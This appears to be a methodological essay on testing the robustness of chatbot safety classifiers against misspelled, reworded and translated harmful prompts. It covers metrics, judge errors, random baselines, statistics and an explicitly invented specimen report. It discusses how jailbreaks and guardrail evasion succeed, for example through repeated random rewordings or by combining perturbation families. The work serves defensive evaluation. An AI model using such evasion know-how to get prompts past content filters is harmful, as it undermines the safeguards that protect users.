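The attack success rate excludes prompts that the classifier missed before perturbation, so it can favour a weak classifier. Another classifier with a clean recall of 0.60 and an attack success rate of 0.10 has a robust recall of only 0.54. It lets more harmful prompts through than the first classifier, even though its attack success rate is a third as high.

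Another measure is the average miss rate over all the variants tried. It suits changes that people make by accident, since a hurried typist sends one version and doesn't look for the worst. It says little about an attacker with several tries. If the classifier misses each of ten variants 5% of the time, and the misses are independent, the average miss rate is 5%, but the share of prompts with at least one missed variant is

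$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The same 5% average could also mean that 5% of prompts have a missed variant, if the misses all fall on the same prompts, or that 50% do, if no prompt has more than one. Real misses probably overlap, because a prompt that the classifier barely flags is easy to disguise in several ways. If each of five kinds of typo got 6% of prompts past a classifier, about 27% of prompts would get past with at least one kind if the misses were independent, and fewer if they tended to fall on the same prompts. Testers therefore have to count both the share of variants missed and the share of prompts with at least one miss, because neither can be worked out from the other.

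### The worst case within a family and across families

For perturbation family $k$, let $V_k(x_i)$ be the variants of prompt $x_i$ that the tester tried, including the original. The worst case within the family is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x') > \tau \ \text{for all}\ x' \in V_k(x_i)\big].$$

The worst case across families, $R_\cup$, uses the same formula with all the families' variants pooled for each prompt, just as union accuracy pools attacks under several norms. If $c$ is the clean recall, then

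$$c - \sum_k (c - R_k) \;\le\; R_\cup \;\le\; \min_k R_k.$$

If a classifier has a clean recall of 0.90 and robust recalls of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 on three families, its robust recall on their union could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.60. Finding the exact value requires per-prompt results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends per-example reporting, but notes that the result for the single strongest attack is often very close to the combined figure. That is more plausible for several norm-bounded attacks on the same image than for misspelling and translation, which may well defeat a classifier on different prompts.

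The union also leaves out combined perturbations. A prompt that is both reworded and misspelled belongs to neither family, so a tester who wants to cover such prompts has to define another family.

### Whether the misses are real

A test report has to define the set of allowed perturbations precisely enough for another team to rebuild it. Morris and colleagues ran a search on one model that succeeded 93% of the time under one set of limits and 5% under another, so a success rate reported without the limits is nearly meaningless.

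A tester needs to check the original labels before perturbing the examples. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks of two OpenAI models succeeded most often on prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten prompts in that category and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline.

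The check on changed inputs matters as much, and an automated judge's mistakes can distort a comparison even when its overall accuracy is the same on both sides. If a share $\alpha$ of attacks truly succeed, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the true successes and a share $u$ of the failures, the expected reported rate is

$$t\,\alpha + u\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and a judge classifies the outcomes with 80% accuracy for both. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge would report 46% if it counted 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, and 60% if it counted 90% and 30%.

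A judge of label preservation can distort a comparison between families in the same way. It may handle misspelled threats well but accept many rewordings that are no longer threats, which would make rewording look more dangerous than it is. The report should therefore give the judge's error rates for each family. The misses that count towards the worst case are few enough for people to read in full. The example above has 81, one for each prompt that the search defeated.

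### Budgets and curves

Three typing errors and ten degrees of rotation have no common unit, so a tester can state each budget in its natural unit and add a measure that applies to every family, such as the share of changed inputs to which human readers still give the original label. Two families are then roughly comparable at budgets where that share is the same, say 95%. Kang and colleagues give similar advice on choosing ranges for image changes. A badly chosen unit can also mislead within one family. In one case, a drift of 0.02 per coordinate turned out to rotate embeddings by 31 degrees instead of 1.

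Even with matched ranges, doubling the budget may strengthen one attack much more than another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would still hold if either scale were stretched or compressed. For example, "Classifier A does better than B at every budget" would still hold, but "A's robustness declines faster under misspelling than under rewording" might not.

Plotting robust recall against budget requires little more than one number per prompt, the smallest budget at which the classifier misses it. Suppose a classifier flags five unaltered prompts. It first misses two of them at one edit, a third at three edits and a fourth at four, and it never misses the fifth. Its robust recall is 100% at a budget of zero edits, 60% at one or two, 40% at three and 20% at four.

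If the curve shows robust recall rising as the budget grows, the search has missed failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises extending the curve until every attack succeeds, but for structured families it should stop at the budget where readers would no longer give the perturbed texts their original labels, even if robust recall is still high.

### The threshold and harmless inputs

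The tester should fix the operating threshold on separate data before looking at any perturbed inputs. Otherwise the developer can lower it until the classifier flags the perturbed harmful prompts and report the improvement as robustness. Comparisons between classifiers are fairer when each threshold is set to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless prompts than when every classifier uses the same threshold. Achara and Chhabra applied a threshold of 0.5 to the scores of different moderation services, but 0.5 may correspond to a much higher false positive rate for one service than for another.

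Tests should also apply the same perturbations to harmless prompts as to harmful ones. One of the Granite Guardian models caught every harmful prompt written with lookalike characters, but it did so by flagging nearly everything written that way, which a test on harmful prompts alone would not have revealed. The average false positive rate over perturbed harmless prompts shows how often ordinary users will encounter false alarms. The share of harmless prompts with at least one flagged variant matters when someone may be trying to cause them.

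*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) recommends plotting accuracy and robustness together, because a classifier that improves on one and gets worse on the other isn't clearly better. For guardrails, the natural axes are robust recall and the false positive rate on perturbed harmless inputs, with one plot for each perturbation family.

### Access, effort and the random baseline

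A robust recall of 80% means something very different after ten tries per prompt than after ten thousand. The report has to state whether the search had access to verdicts, scores or gradients, how many versions of each prompt it tried, and which settings it used.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how unequal effort can make one attack method falsely appear better than another. In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, the new one succeeded on 89% of prompts and the older one on 31%. But the new method drew 392 responses to each prompt and kept the most promising, whereas the older one got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will work. The two rates measure success over different numbers of attempts, so they don't show which method is better.

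A random baseline with the same number of tries would have exposed the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues ran one on Llama 2 7B, an older chatbot. They asked it 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as harmful. The prompts came from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. The best method in that study scored 88%, with about as many tries but a different judge, and many of the others scored below 60%.

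The baseline matters for guardrails too, especially those that write their verdict as text. Young showed each prompt to each guardrail once, with a little randomness enabled. If a guardrail misses a prompt 5% of the time by chance, at least one of ten identical submissions will get through about 40% of the time. A tester who tried ten rewordings instead would see the same rate even if the wording had no effect, and might wrongly blame the wording.

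A fixed set of attacks can overstate robustness, because a real adversary can adapt to the classifier.

### Training, version and date

A developer may have trained the classifier on the same perturbations a tester uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that testing only with the attacks used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, and that broad tests such as random rotation lose their purpose if developers train on them. A report should say which families the developer held out from training, or "unknown" if the tester can't find out, as is often the case for outside testers.

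The version and date matter because companies replace models without changing the product name. Achara and Chhabra named the version of OpenAI's moderation model that they tested, text-moderation-007, and suggested running their changed comments on its successors. This is an easy way to check whether a known weakness remains, but it can't establish that the new version is robust, because that version may have other weaknesses within the same allowed set.

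### Three hundred prompts, not three thousand

Ten variants of each of 300 prompts give 3,000 verdicts but only 300 independent units. Variants of one prompt share its subject and much of its wording, so the classifier often gets them all right or all wrong. If $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number of variants of each, $p$ the average miss rate and $\rho$ the correlation between verdicts on variants of the same prompt, the standard error is

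$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}.$$

Suppose the average miss rate is 20%. Treating all 3,000 verdicts as independent gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the verdicts on the ten variants have a correlation of 0.5, the true margin is 3.4 points. If all ten always get the same verdict, it is 4.5 points, the same as if the tester had tried only one.

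Resampling by prompt accounts for this without a formula. The tester draws 300 prompts at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and includes all the variants of each prompt drawn. The tester then calculates the measure on this new set, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Young's intervals come from resampling individual predictions, which works when each prompt appears once but would produce intervals that are too narrow for a test with ten variants of each prompt.

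Robust recall has one result per prompt, so the ordinary confidence interval formula also works. A robust recall of 189 out of 300 prompts has a margin of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Trying more variants doesn't narrow the margin, although it may lower robust recall by finding more failures. The interval also doesn't account for labelling errors or failures that the search missed.

Prompts can also be related because they share a request or a template. Putting each of 100 unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates makes 8,400 prompts but provides only 84 templates for judging how others would perform. One option is a mixed model, which estimates separately how much results vary between requests, between templates and by chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for AI benchmarks generally,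 partly because they also estimate each item's difficulty. NIST, which published the work, reports that in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. All three benchmarks consist of ordinary questions, so the method's value for adversarial tests has yet to be shown.

Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts calls for a paired test. Young used McNemar's, which looks only at prompts on which the two disagree. If $b$ prompts defeat only the first classifier and $c$ prompts defeat only the second, the statistic is

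$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose one classifier withstands 15 more prompts than another. If 20 prompts are withstood only by the first and 5 only by the second, the statistic is 9 and the p-value is about 0.003. If those counts are 40 and 25, the statistic is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.06, so the same lead is much weaker evidence. Young compared ten guardrails, which make 45 pairs, and lowered the significance cut-off to 0.0011 to allow for that, so even the first result would not be significant.

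### Who chooses the weights of a pooled score

Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy of 85.3% in Young's study is close to its accuracy on public prompts because 1,300 of the 1,445 prompts were public. Giving the public and new sets equal weight would lower the overall accuracy to 62.4%. Neither weighting reflects how often a guardrail receives each kind of prompt in use.

A pooled score is reasonable for accidental changes if the weights come from real traffic. A company deploying a classifier can weight the families by how many of its users misspell words and how many write in a second language, then estimate how often the classifier will fail those users. A company with different users would need different weights.

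When evasion is deliberate, the attacker will use whichever family works, in effect giving it all the weight. Average robustness can rise while robustness to the worst family falls, so the union across families is the right summary. Averages over classifiers are even less useful to someone choosing one. Bassani and Sanchez report that one added token fools guardrails 44.5% of the time, but this is an average over 15 models and need not be close to the rate for any of them.

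### What existing guidance covers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, whose checklist dates from February 2019, already contains much of this advice. It recommends stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, plotting budget curves and listing every attack setting. It also warns against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

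Five years later, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) used the checklist to find basic errors in the evaluation of a published defence called Sabre. The original evaluation had no random-noise test, and its 100-step search found fewer failures than a single step did. The researchers should have recognised from this that the search was broken. The evaluation also reported 30% accuracy for a standard rival defence at a budget where the true figure is over 90%.

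The 2019 checklist has gaps for structured families. It suggests rotations, shifts and common corruptions as extra tests for general-purpose image defences, but it assumes the changes are small enough to preserve the label and gives no procedure for checking this. It describes comparisons between defences built for different norms as meaningless but offers no common unit, and it doesn't recommend measuring false alarms on harmless inputs changed in the same way.

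Vassilev and colleagues, whose taxonomy of attacks NIST published in March 2025, complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They also want developers of a new defence to try to break it themselves, including with kinds of attack it was not designed for. Their examples show why structured changes matter. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. But the discussion of evaluation gives no template for reporting such changes.

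Newer documents mostly concern other kinds of tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. A search that generates new inputs in response to a classifier's scores doesn't fit that description well, and NIST expects to produce separate guidelines for other types of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a July best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, even the parts that could be automated.

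In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests for their own purposes. The method is meant for many kinds of AI system, so a company could presumably use it to plan a guardrail test, but the company would still have to choose the perturbation families, the budgets and the measures.

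### A specimen report

The following report, its classifier (Heron 2.1) and all its figures are invented. The report shows how little space the necessary information takes. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from resampling by prompt.

| Line | Heron 2.1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. Version and dates | Version 2.1, text prompts only, tested 8–12 June 2026 |
| 2. Operating threshold | 0.62, fixed beforehand to flag 1% of 5,000 other harmless prompts |
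| 3. Unaltered prompts flagged | 270 of 300 harmful, 90% (87–93%); 12 of 1,000 harmless, 1.2% |
| 4. Access | Scores, but no weights or gradients |
| 5. Label check | A language model during the search; two people confirmed every counted miss |

| Line | Misspelling | Rewording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Allowed set | Single-character edits | Any wording of the same request | Fixed translations into five named languages |
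| 7. Budgets | 1, 2 or 3 edits | Up to 25%, 50% or 100% of words changed | All five languages |
| 8. Labels kept, in 200 random variants per budget | 99%, 98%, 97% | 98%, 96%, 92% | 96% |
| 9. Rejected variants still harmful, of 100 | 4 | 22 | None rejected by the model |
| 10. Used in training | Yes | No | Two of the five languages |
| 11. Versions tried per prompt | 200 | 200 | 5 |
| 12. Average recall, random variants | 87% | 81% | 80% |
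| 13. Robust recall, random draws | 81% | 69% | Not needed |
| 14. Robust recall, search, by budget | 86%, 81%, 77% (72–82%) | 79%, 70%, 63% (58–68%) | 68% (63–73%) |
| 15. Attack success rate | 14% | 30% | 24% |
| 16. False positives, harmless prompts changed the same way | 1.9% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 17. Robust recall, all three families | 47% (41–53%) | | |

Lines 12, 13, 15, 16 and 17 use the largest budget.

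**Lines 1 to 3** show how the classifier, Heron, performs on unperturbed prompts. It flags 1.2% of harmless prompts, close to its 1% target, so the threshold seems to suit the test data. It misses 30 harmful prompts, and those count as failures in every perturbation family.

The results apply only to the level of access given in line 4. A customer who sees only verdicts would probably find fewer failures, and someone with a copy of the model might find more.

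**Lines 5 to 9** show how far to trust the misses. People confirmed each one, so few of them should be harmless texts that Heron correctly let through. But line 9 shows that of 100 rewordings the language model discarded for changing the request, 22 were still harmful. Some of those might have got past Heron, so the robust recall for rewording is probably a little too high. This is much less of a problem for misspelling.

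Given line 10, the misspelling result is the least informative about how Heron handles unfamiliar changes. Rewording was entirely new to Heron. Translation covers both familiar languages and three unfamiliar ones, so separate figures for those three would be more useful than the combined figure.

Lines 11 to 13 separate ordinary use from deliberate search. Someone who rewords a harmful prompt once, at random, gets past Heron 19% of the time. With 200 random rewordings of each prompt, the tester got 31% of the prompts past it, and the guided search raised this only to 37%. Repeated random attempts therefore help an attacker more than the added skill of a guided search. For translation, the tester tried every permitted version, so no search was needed, but a different translator's wording could still give another result.

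Line 14 shows the budget curves, which fall steadily, as expected. Readers kept 97% of labels with three misspellings and 96% with half the words changed, so these two budgets are roughly comparable. Robust recall is 77% with three misspellings and 70% with half the words changed. Heron therefore seems weaker against rewording than against misspelling when labels are preserved about equally well, but the difference is small enough to need a paired test.

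**Line 15** follows from lines 3 and 14. For rewording, the search succeeded on 81 of the 270 prompts that Heron had flagged, or 30%.

Heron flags 6.8% of translated harmless prompts (line 16), more than five times its usual rate, and still misses more harmful prompts when they are translated than when they are misspelled. Raising the threshold for translated text would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful prompts through, so Heron needs better training in those languages.

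**Line 17** is the relevant figure for a company worried about deliberate evasion. The three robust recalls average 69%, but the classifier caught only 141 of the 300 prompts, or 47%, under all three families. The tester didn't try prompts that were both translated and misspelled, and an attacker who combined changes might lower the figure further.
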